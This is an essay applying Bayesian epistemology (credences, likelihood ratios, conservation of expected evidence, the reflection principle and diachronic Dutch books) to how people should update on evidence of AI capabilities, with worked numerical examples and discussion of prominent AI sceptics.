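# Rational Updating on Evidence of AI Capability and the Problem of Unfalsifiable Scepticism

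## Degrees of belief, evidence and claims about what AI can do

People who follow artificial intelligence disagree widely about what AI systems can do now and will soon be able to do, and each new result ought to change somebody's mind. Probability theory limits how a rational person may change their mind. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies these limits, treats belief as a matter of degree. It studies how a person's degrees of belief should be consistent with one another and how they should change in response to new evidence.

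Applying those rules to arguments about AI raises two questions. The first is whether a rational person can foresee how their own belief will change. Someone might say, "I doubt that AI can do original science, but I expect next year's models to convince me." That remark is odd, and explaining why takes a little mathematics. The second question is how to judge someone whose doubt no result reduces, even after they have watched AI systems pass professional exams and prove theorems. Such a view may be unfalsifiable, meaning that its holder would count no obtainable result against it, but it may still be right. A confident believer in AI's abilities can be just as unresponsive to evidence.

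### Credence and Bayes's rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two core rules for credences. The first is that they must behave like probabilities, never negative and adding up to 1 across all the possibilities. The second is that when a person learns something, they must reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the new evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor. The best-known argument for the first rule is that breaking it can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they will have spent $105 to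 receive $100.

A person's credence before receiving a piece of evidence is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior. The encyclopedia gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending starlight. Einstein's theory entailed this effect and most physicists had not expected it, so their credence in the theory had to rise substantially.

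Evidence about AI is seldom so clean. A capable system can fail a test through bad luck, and an incapable one can pass because the answers were in its training data. What matters then is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes's rule for a claim H and evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

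Writing the same equation for not-H and dividing one by the other makes P(E) cancel, which leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a software buyer gives credence 0.2 to the claim that a certain model can find security flaws in unfamiliar code. The buyer thinks that a model with this ability would pass the seller's test 90% of the time, and that a model without it would still pass 30% of the time, because some of the problems may have leaked. The model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and the posterior is 3/7, about 0.43. Had the model failed, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.7, the odds 1 to 28, and the posterior about 0.03. (Weighted by how likely the buyer thought each result,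 those two posteriors average exactly 0.2, as the theorem called conservation of expected evidence requires.)

The buyer's credence has doubled, but the buyer can still reasonably think the claim is more likely false than true. A colleague with the same prior who thinks leaks are almost impossible, and gives an incapable model only a 3% chance of passing, gets a likelihood ratio of 30 and ends at 0.88. Most of their apparent disagreement about the model comes from their different views of the test.

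The odds form also shows two cases in which evidence leaves a credence unchanged. If the evidence is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays the same, however impressive the result. If the prior is exactly zero, multiplying by any ratio still gives zero. The rule does not determine which prior a person should start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. On the subjective view, two people can see the same AI results and disagree indefinitely without either breaking a rule.

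### What a capability claim is

A capability claim is a claim that an AI system can do a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The conditions include what tools the system has, how many attempts it gets, how much the attempts may cost and how much a human helps. "AI can do mathematics" specifies none of these. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made two more specific claims about 2027 in the podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. An observer could check both claims once someone had specified the number of attempts.

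Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, but adds that it can't serve as his video editor. A job like that is a bundle of tasks whose conditions nobody has written down, so it is hard to say exactly what the system lacks.

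### Four claims that one result can support unequally

Arguments about AI often slide between four claims:

1. The system passed a certain test.
2. It has the ability that the test was meant to show.
3. AI systems will have some wider set of abilities by a given date.
4. The system really understands what it is doing.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where people are tested for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. One can check whether the tasks cover every important part of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether they correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not on tests of different ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can lack construct validity. It can leave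 out part of the ability, or something irrelevant can affect the score. Irrelevant influences are harder to detect because they may push scores up or down.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, observes that AI researchers often report results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as if these were general capabilities, although leaked test items and marking errors distort the scores. Its statistical model uses a large sample of benchmark results to estimate a few underlying abilities separately from each language model's size. These estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than formulas that start from size. Benchmark scores therefore carry information about something broader than the test, though a single score may carry little.

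*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares three accounts of test validity from the philosophy of psychology. On the causal account, a test is valid only if a real ability produces the scores. On the nomological account, it is enough that the scores correlate with other measurements in the way a theory predicts. On the inferential account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions behind each interpretation of a score. The paper argues for the nomological account for language models because it does not require showing that "reasoning" exists as a thing inside them. Two people could therefore agree on every score, agree that a model has an ability in the nomological sense, and still disagree about what is going on inside the model.

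The claim about real understanding falls in that remaining space, though some researchers have tried to make it testable by experiment. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tests of language models on tasks in invented languages and presents the results as evidence that the models do form abstractions by way of meaning. The tasks were hard for the same models, despite their strong scores on established benchmarks, and the paper's preferred explanation is that some of those benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. The experiments therefore give reason to put more credence in a version of the claim that models understand, and less weight on their passing other tests.

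A recent result shows how differently the same evidence can affect credence in the four claims. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. They have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the example below, an imaginary person gives each claim a credence of 0.2 and then hears of the proof. The likelihood ratios are that person's own.

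| Claim | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, working with a mathematician, has proved the Riemann hypothesis | no practical limit | 1 |
| Claude can do research mathematics with an expert's help | 50 | 0.93 |
| By the end of 2030, AI will do any office job as well as a competent person | 2 | 0.33 |
| Claude really understands mathematics | 1.1 | 0.22 |

The forecast about office jobs gets a ratio of only 2 because the proof is what one would expect if AI were becoming good at everything, but also roughly what one would expect if AI were becoming very good at work that a computer can check and staying mediocre at other work.

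The ratio is 1.1 because this person thinks understanding involves something more, perhaps conscious insight, that a system could lack while writing every line of the proof. Someone who thinks understanding a subject means being able to do such work would also put 50 in that row, and end at 0.93. Proofs of more theorems won't resolve their disagreement, because it is about what "understanding" means. They would make more progress by naming a task that they expect only a system with understanding to manage.

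### Doubts about ability, pace, method and economic effect

From here on, a sceptic is someone who gives a claim or forecast about AI capability much lower credence than its proponents do. Calling someone a sceptic does not imply that they are wrong. The Last Invention's *The AI Skeptics* (2026), a podcast episode, sorts sceptics into three camps: those who call AI a grift, those who think language models are the wrong path, and those who expect AI to be a powerful but ordinary technology that institutions adopt slowly. When weighing evidence, it helps to sort sceptics by exactly what they doubt, because a result may be relevant to one doubt but not another.

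Gebru, a computer scientist, and Bender, a linguist, doubt AI's present abilities. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay that warns against AI companies' hype and appeared in Japanese before the Riemann proof, they argue that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they looked, and that the much-reported hacks by AI systems were due to poor security. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also contends that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines". On that view, "how capable is AI?" has no good answer, though "can this program do this task?" may have one.

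Erdil's doubts are about pace. He and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research using a fixed stock of computing power, the improved systems do the research better still, and the loop continues long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both accept that the gap is not vast. Evidence four times as probable if the loop is coming as if it is not would move Erdil from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to 50%, or even odds.

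Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he grants that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but points out that robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained. He expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models", which predict how the physical world will respond to an action, and he chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds them. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese trade report, reports his supporting arithmetic. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces) at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes,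 which is also roughly 100 terabytes. This arithmetic shows only that the two quantities are similar, so the argument also relies on the premise that text captures a narrow and abstract slice of what people know. Because the conclusion is about text alone, a human-level system that had also trained on video would not refute it.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt the economic effect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They nonetheless call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would already double incomes in about 15 years. Explosive growth, they argue, needs five assumptions to hold together:

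- automation spreads fast through the whole economy;
- spending stays high on the things that get automated;
- there are buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value;
- AI automates research, and technology grows explosively as a result.

If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 17% of the time.

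Such forecasts depend heavily on their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that apply the same formula to AI's effect on productivity but reach very different answers because they use different inputs. Economic data so far barely help to distinguish between the camps. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that effects on American productivity and jobs appear small to date. Moll and Imas would expect that, but so would anyone who thinks the explosion is real and a few years off. The Riemann proof is also weak evidence here, since Moll and Imas had already assumed that such results would keep coming. They have bet that real growth per head in the United States will stay below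 15% in every year through 2033, and a single year above that would be strong evidence against their view.

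## Why present belief must equal expected future belief

Someone who says "I doubt that AI can do original science, but I expect next year's models to convince me" may doubt that today's models can do original science but expect that next year's will. These views are consistent because they are about different systems. The remark is odd only if it concerns a single fixed claim, such as that some AI system will make an original scientific discovery by the end of 2028. Someone who gives that claim a credence of 0.2 today and expects to give it 0.6 in a year thinks that the coming evidence will, on balance, support it. That expectation is already a reason to believe the claim, so it is hard to see why their credence is still 0.2.

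### The theorem for one observation

Suppose a person is about to learn whether E is true, where E might be "the system passes the test". A claim H can be true along with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The probability of H and E together is the probability of E times the probability of H given E, and likewise for not-E. Substituting gives

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

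The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is, which completes the proof. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the result its current name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation (*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Alignment Forum wiki).

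Suppose a person gives credence 0.2 to the claim that a system can diagnose faults in electrical circuits. They are about to give it a test that systems with this ability pass 90% of the time and systems without it pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems that all look the same to this person, 200 would have the ability, and 180 of those would pass. The other 800 would lack it, but 80 of them would pass anyway. So 260 systems would pass, of which 180, or about 69%, have the ability. Of the 740 that would fail, only 20, or about 3%, have it.

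| Result | Chance of this result | Credence afterwards | Change in credence | Chance × change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system passes | 0.26 | 0.692 | +0.492 | +0.128 |
| The system fails | 0.74 | 0.027 | −0.173 | −0.128 |

The last column shows that the large, unlikely rise exactly balances the small, likely fall, so the average stays at 0.2. This is because sorting 1,000 systems into those that passed and those that failed doesn't change how many of them have the ability.

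The person in this example should expect to end up with a lower credence, since there is a 74% chance of that. Abram Demski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, warns against reading the theorem as a ban on predicting the direction of one's next change of mind. The theorem only rules out expecting one's credence to change on average.

### A sequence of observations

The same holds at every step when the evidence arrives bit by bit. If Cₙ is the person's credence after n observations, then

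the expected value of Cₙ₊₁, given the first n observations, is Cₙ.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is another example, because expected wealth after the next round equals current wealth, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose the circuit-testing system passes, and the person then gives it another test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of those on the original test. Their credence is now 0.69, so they give a further pass a probability of about 0.65. That would take them to 0.95, while a failure would take them back to 0.20. The average of these is 0.69 again. A run of good results therefore gives no reason to expect a further rise, because the present credence has already absorbed it. Chaining the steps together shows that today's credence must equal the expected credence at any later date, whether that is next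 week or 2030. (Statisticians can use this property to check a long record of someone's forecasts for drift.)

### What can count as support

If the two changes must balance, they can't both be upward. A result can support a view only if its absence would have counted against it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. Spee described accusers who treated a bad life as evidence of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, because witches take care to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Each inference may have sounded plausible on its own, but credence in a woman's guilt can't coherently rise whichever result is observed.

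The constraint applies to the whole set of possible results, which matters when there are more than two. An interrogator could consistently treat both terror and perfect calm as signs of guilt, provided he treated ordinary nervousness as a sign of innocence. Spee's accusers, however, treated no result as a sign of innocence.

Both sides in arguments about AI can make this mistake. A sceptic might take a failed test as evidence that a system is weak, but dismiss a pass because the answers had probably leaked. If a pass doesn't change the sceptic's credence that the system is capable, a failure must not change it either, because no possible rise would balance the fall. A believer might count each success as a sign of ability and blame each failure on a badly written prompt. The believer must also either count failures as evidence against ability or stop counting successes as evidence for it.

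It follows that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though it is often weak. Consider a person who gives credence 0.2 to the claim that some model can design a working drug, when nobody has shown it doing so. If a capable model had only a 5% chance of being shown to do this by now, the lack of a demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers the credence to 0.19. If many people have been trying hard, and that chance was 90%, the ratio is 0.1 and the credence falls to 0.02. Both figures assume that nobody could have faked a demonstration. The fact that nobody has seen an AI do something is therefore strong evidence against the capability only when people have looked for it.

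Yudkowsky also concludes that a person can seek evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it. Someone who wants to believe in the circuit-testing system could choose an easier test, which systems without the ability pass 60% of the time. The chance of a pass rises from 26% to 66%, but a pass now raises the credence only to 0.27, and a failure lowers it to 0.06, so the expected credence is still 0.2. This holds only if the person accounts for how easy the test is. Someone who reacted to the easy test as if it were the hard one could expect to become more confident.

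### Betting against a foreseeable change of mind

The usual argument that breaking this rule is irrational is a Dutch book argument, which shows that the person faces a guaranteed loss, like the person who paid $105 for tickets that would return $100. The difference is that these bets are made at different times. In the simplest case, a person gives a claim a probability of 0.2 today and is sure of giving it 0.6 next year. Today they will sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and next year they will buy it back for $60. They lose $40 whether or not the claim is true.

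Usually a person doesn't know in advance how their mind will change, so the bookmaker needs an extra bet. The philosopher David Lewis devised the general argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Take the circuit test again, and suppose that the person is stubborn. A pass ought to move them to 0.69, but they will go only to 0.50. A failure will move them to 0.03, as it should. Their expected future credence is then 0.15, which is 0.05 too low. A bookmaker who knows their habits can do this:

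1. Before the test, the bookmaker sells them, for $69.23, a ticket worth $100 if the system has the ability, and promises to refund the price if the system fails the test. They think this fair, because 0.6923 is their present credence in the ability given a pass.
2. The bookmaker also sells them a side bet for $5, which pays $19.23 if the system passes. This too looks fair, since they give a pass a probability of 0.26.
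3. If the system passes, the bookmaker offers $50 to buy back the ticket, and they accept because their credence is now 0.50.

If the system fails, they get their refund but lose the $5 side bet. If it passes, they make $14.23 on the side bet but lose $19.23 on the ticket. Either way they lose $5, which is the ticket's $100 value multiplied by 0.05, the amount by which their expected future credence falls short of their present one.

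The bookmaker is hypothetical, but the bets show that the person's plan for changing their mind conflicts with their own present view of what the test would show. Some philosophers doubt that this makes the person irrational. David Christensen compares beliefs held at different times to the beliefs of different people, who can disagree without either being inconsistent. Skyrms (1993) replies that the argument is about a strategy for updating, which a person holds at a single time, and that it seems weak only if we look just at a pair of beliefs from two dates. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, adds that nobody could reason or plan if their earlier and later selves had no more in common than two strangers. These replies seem right about the stubborn person, whose plan for responding to evidence conflicts with their current credences. They are less convincing when applied to someone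 who merely suspects that their future self will make mistakes.

### From the theorem to the reflection principle

That suspicion matters because the theorem concerns only present credences, including the present credence in H given E. It doesn't guarantee that the person will really adopt that credence after learning E. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule about the beliefs a person will actually have, called the reflection principle. In symbols it is

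P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

A person who follows the reflection principle treats their future self as an expert. If they learn only that they will assign a claim a probability of 0.7 next year, they assign it 0.7 now. If they are unsure what they will think, their present credence equals their expected future credence, which is the average of the credences they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

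Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book of the same form as the one above. But there seem to be clear cases in which a sensible person would violate it. In Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take LSQ knows they will soon be 99% sure they can fly, but they shouldn't believe it now. Van Fraassen (1995) compares such examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind, and answers them with an argument that doesn't rely on Dutch books.

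Briggs's solution is to limit the principle to people who are certain that they will update by Bayes's rule and that what they take as evidence will be true. For them, given some idealizations about self-knowledge, the principle follows from the laws of probability. Briggs argues that the Dutch book against everyone else reveals only self-doubt, which is less serious than incoherence. A person who believes that their own beliefs conflict must be mistaken somewhere, but their beliefs could still be consistent. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) denies that self-doubt alone exposes a person to a sure loss. The bookmaker's profit is guaranteed only if the person is assumed to be infallible in certain ways. Without that assumption, someone who violates the principle but does update by Bayes's rule cannot be made to lose for certain, though someone who updates by any other rule still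 can.

So a foreseeable change of belief is always a sign that something is unusual, and the person who foresees it should explain what. There are several possible explanations.

### Expecting to be misled or to forget

A person who doesn't fully trust their future self needn't ignore its opinion. Briggs gives a formula for how far to discount it:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the person expects r to overshoot what the evidence will by then support. Patrick Maher's example of Persi, an eloquent magician, shows how it works. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that whatever Persi announces, you will come away certain of it. If Persi knows, the announcement is right, and if Persi is guessing, it is right half the time. So it has a 95% chance of being right. On learning today that you will end up certain of heads,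 you should move to 0.95. D is 0.05.

Suppose a manager is about to attend a salesperson's polished product demonstration. The manager expects to leave it 90% sure that the system can run an office, but thinks the evidence in it will justify only 50%. The manager can coherently give the claim a probability of 0.5 today while expecting to give it 0.9 tomorrow. (Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay on AI risk discusses foreseen shifts that come from gut feeling.) But only someone who thinks tomorrow's belief will be too high can use this excuse, so it doesn't help a person who expects next year's results to persuade them *rightly*. The manager should also try to avoid the mistake they foresee. Maher (1992) argues in *Diachronic Rationality* that although the reflection principle is not a requirement of rationality, under suitable conditions it is irrational to go through with a shift that violates it.

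Luc Bovens's example of a small-town scientist is closer to the position of many people who follow AI. The scientist seems to have strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower their confidence now, even though the evidence for doubt hasn't arrived yet, because nothing is wrong with the judgement they expect to have later. By the same reasoning, a researcher who thinks a model has just done something remarkable, but knows that most such reports look less impressive under scrutiny, should discount this one now. A sceptic who has repeatedly had to concede, and expects to concede again for good reasons, should partly concede now.

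It can be unclear whether a future change of mind will be an improvement. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects that studying at a university full of voluntarists about belief would make them a theist. If they see this as an education, they should move towards theism today. If they think it would partly educate them and partly corrupt their standards, they should still move, but less far. They can stay where they are only if they see it purely as corruption. Someone about to take a job at an AI company, who expects to become a believer in rapid progress within a year, faces the same choice. If they think their future colleagues are well informed, they should give the expected conversion some weight now.

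Memory loss is a different sort of excuse. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace their memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller now on the mountain path is certain of being there, but knows that on arrival they will assign a probability of only 0.5 to having come that way, since they would have the same memories either way. Their memory works perfectly throughout, but they lose the ability to tell that it does. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that when evidence deteriorates like this, a person should keep the beliefs that their earlier evidence supported. Abandoning them would foreseeably make the person's beliefs less accurate and expose them to simple Dutch books.

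Forgetting could make a person's beliefs about AI drift in a foreseeable direction, for example if they remember the striking successes and forget the failures. But forgetting does little to justify this drift in anyone who can keep notes.

### Noticing successes more easily than failures

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a person who will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Their expected future credence in heads is 0.75, although their present credence is 0.5. A reader who hears about AI's successes but doesn't notice the silence after a failure is in much the same position. In the circuit example, this reader would move to 0.69 after a pass and stay at 0.20 after a failure, so their expected future credence is about 0.33.

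This looks careless, because a person who knows how they react could reason, "I'm still unsure, so it must have landed tails." Zollman and Dorst point out that this reasoning requires the person to know their own credences, and some philosophers think a rational person may not know them. Whether a bookmaker can exploit someone who lacks this knowledge depends on how the betting works and how reliably the person acts on their credences. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such a person is hard to classify as rational or irrational.

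Dorst has separately argued, more boldly, that standard Bayesians are wrong and that it can be rational to foresee which way one's beliefs will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view. One of Dorst's examples is a word puzzle in which someone sees letters with gaps, such as C_RT_N, and has to judge whether any word fits. If they find "carton", they know that one does. If they find nothing, there may be no word, or they may have missed a hint they should have noticed, so they don't know how far to lower their credence.

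Tests of an AI system can give ambiguous evidence. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to do a task, the model can do it, but a failed search may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't find the right wording. On the standard view, this ambiguity only makes a failed search weak evidence. Suppose the tester's credence that the model has the ability is 0.5, and the tester would find a working prompt half the time if it did. There is a 25% chance that the tester finds a prompt and raises this credence to 1, and a 75% chance that the search fails and the credence falls to 0.33, so the expected credence is still 0.5. Dorst would allow the tester to stay above 0.33 after a failed search, and so to expect, before searching, that their credence will rise on average.

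If Dorst is right, ambiguous evidence excuses a foreseeable drift towards belief in AI's abilities. The excuse is limited, because testers can measure how often their search finds an ability in models known to have it. The better they know that rate, the less ambiguous a failed search becomes.

### Infinitely many possible observations

The rule can fail even for a reasoner without human weaknesses if there are infinitely many possible observations. The proof above added two parts, and it works equally well for any finite number of possible observations. For infinitely many, it also needs countable additivity, the assumption that if infinitely many mutually exclusive events can be listed as first, second, third and so on, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

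Some theorists, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, require additivity only for finitely many events. This allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win. Schwarz gives a more physical example in a blog post. A universe has been producing stars at regular intervals forever, each star keeps gaining planets, and exactly one planet has exploded. Older stars have more planets, so it would be odd to think the explosion more likely among the youngest 100 stars than among the next 100, or among the youngest million than among the next million. No countably additive probability can satisfy all of these constraints.

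Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996 that a person who gives up countable additivity may be able to reason to a foregone conclusion. Suppose a fair coin decides how someone picks a whole number. After heads they use the infinite lottery, which gives each number probability zero. After tails they pick 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Before seeing the number, an onlooker gives heads a credence of 0.5. Whichever number comes up had some chance after tails and none after heads, so an onlooker who follows Bayes's rule will lower their credence in heads to zero. They know this before they see the number. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, calls a result of this kind seemingly paradoxical.

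This can't excuse a foreseeable change of mind about AI, because any test, or any set of tests that people could run and record, has finitely many possible scores.

### Learning by thought alone

Probability theory also assumes that a person already knows all the logical consequences of what they believe, but real people learn many of these by thinking. Someone might give credence 0.1 to the claim that the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is 7, then calculate it and move to 0 or 1 without observing anything new. Their original 0.1 was technically incoherent, because the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth and 0 in every mathematical falsehood. The proof of the theorem therefore doesn't apply to them.

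*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements, and a share in a true statement is worth $1. The prices are the probabilities. The algorithm sets them each day so that no trader that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper proves that, as the algorithm runs, today's price for a statement converges to today's expectation of its later price. The reasoning resembles the Dutch book argument. If prices drifted in a way that an efficient trader could spot, the trader would keep profiting from the drift until it disappeared. Some drift may remain at any particular moment because no trader has yet done the computation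 that would reveal it.

*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* describes a person who learns about a subject, changes their mind, and then realizes that almost any specific fact would have changed it in the same way. In a sense, this violates conservation of expected evidence, because the person's earlier belief failed to reflect something they could have worked out from what they already knew, perhaps that the subject was more complicated than they had assumed. Once they notice the pattern, they can update their belief without waiting for more facts.

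A person who hasn't yet thought through what existing AI results imply may reasonably expect that an hour's thought will change their mind. They might even suspect which way, if most people who have done the thinking went that way. This excuses someone who has just noticed the gap and hasn't had time to act on it, but not someone who has said for three years that they will probably change their mind once they look into the matter.

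### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

Bayes's rule redistributes credence among possibilities that a person has already considered. It provides no way to add a new one, and Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists learning about new theories among the standing complaints against it. Suppose a model gets a surprisingly high score, and an engineer gives credence 0.8 to the answers having leaked and 0.2 to the model having the ability. A colleague then suggests that the marking software may have a bug that counts blank answers as correct, and the engineer gives this explanation 0.25. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that a person should keep the old possibilities in their old proportions, which here splits the remaining 0.75 into 0.60 for a leak and 0.15 for real ability. The engineer's credence in the ability has dropped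 by a quarter, though no new test result has come in.

The theorem doesn't rule out this change, since the engineer had no probability for the bug before the colleague mentioned it. A bookmaker could have exploited the change only by knowing about the bug, and the engineer would then have lost to someone better informed. This matters for AI because progress may come from methods that few people had in mind when they formed their views. A forecaster who never considered that training a network to predict text might produce a system that can write software had no probability for that route. When such systems appeared, the forecaster could change their view substantially without breaking any rule of updating.

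But this excuses only a change that the person didn't foresee. They can't know which new hypotheses will occur to them, but they can know that some will, and they can set aside some credence for "an explanation I haven't thought of". If they also have grounds to think that new ideas will mostly favour one side, as someone might after watching several unforeseen methods succeed, they can divide that credence accordingly. A person who says "somebody will probably find a method I can't imagine, and then I'll believe it" has described one way for the claim to be true, and can give it credence today.

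## Which changes of belief can be foreseen, and how large they may be

The rule that present belief must equal expected future belief restricts only the average change, so a rational person can often predict which way new evidence will move them. In a 2023 essay about people who grow more worried each time a better AI model appears, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an election. Someone who is 99% sure who won is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. They should be 99% sure that their credence will rise from 0.99 to 1, but they can't move to 1 in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to 0.

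Forgetting this can make people overconfident. Carlsmith imagines someone whose candidate has climbed steadily in the polls and who is now 95% sure of a win. To avoid updating predictably, they jump to 100%. If 95% was the right figure, they were wrong to drop their remaining doubt.

Carlsmith thinks a person should usually expect to move towards whatever they already consider more likely. A scientist who doesn't believe in God gives a tiny credence to God appearing before her in flames. Each day that this doesn't happen, she should become very slightly more confident in atheism, and she can predict now that her credence in God will be lower when she dies. Someone who gives a capability claim a credence of 0.2 should likewise usually expect to give it less later on. If they actually expect to give it more, their real credence may not be 0.2.

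### Why evidence tends to favour the truth

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that if a hypothesis is true, informative evidence will on average raise a Bayesian's credence in it. The paper traces the idea through I. J. Good to Alan Turing. Unlike the average in the conservation theorem, this one weights each result by its probability given the true hypothesis, and the person doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

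There is a short proof. Let π be the person's prior in a hypothesis H. For each possible result j, let ρⱼ be its probability if H is true, and λⱼ the overall probability that the person gives it. By Bayes's rule, the posterior after result j is π × ρⱼ/λⱼ. If H is true, result j occurs with probability ρⱼ, so the expected posterior is

π × Σ ρⱼ²/λⱼ.

The sum has to be at least 1. Since the ρⱼ add up to 1 and so do the λⱼ,

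Σ ρⱼ²/λⱼ − 1 = Σ (ρⱼ − λⱼ)²/λⱼ.

The right side consists of squares divided by positive numbers, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if every result is as probable under H as it is overall, in which case the evidence has no bearing on H.

In the circuit-testing example, the person's prior was 0.2, and the test gave the right answer 90% of the time. If the system has the ability, their average credence after the test will be 0.63. If it lacks the ability, the average will be 0.09. They don't know which case they are in, so their expected credence weights the two averages by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2, the same as their prior.

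Evidence that raises a person's credence in a true hypothesis on average can still lower it most of the time. Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded to show five on a fifth of throws instead of a sixth. If it is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her next throw will show another number and lower her credence to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118, and the average comes to 0.1006, just above where she started. Evidence about AI can follow the same pattern. If a capable system would only occasionally do something that an incapable one would almost never do, a person may see a long run of failures, each of which rightly lowers their credence in the capability a little, before one success raises it a lot.

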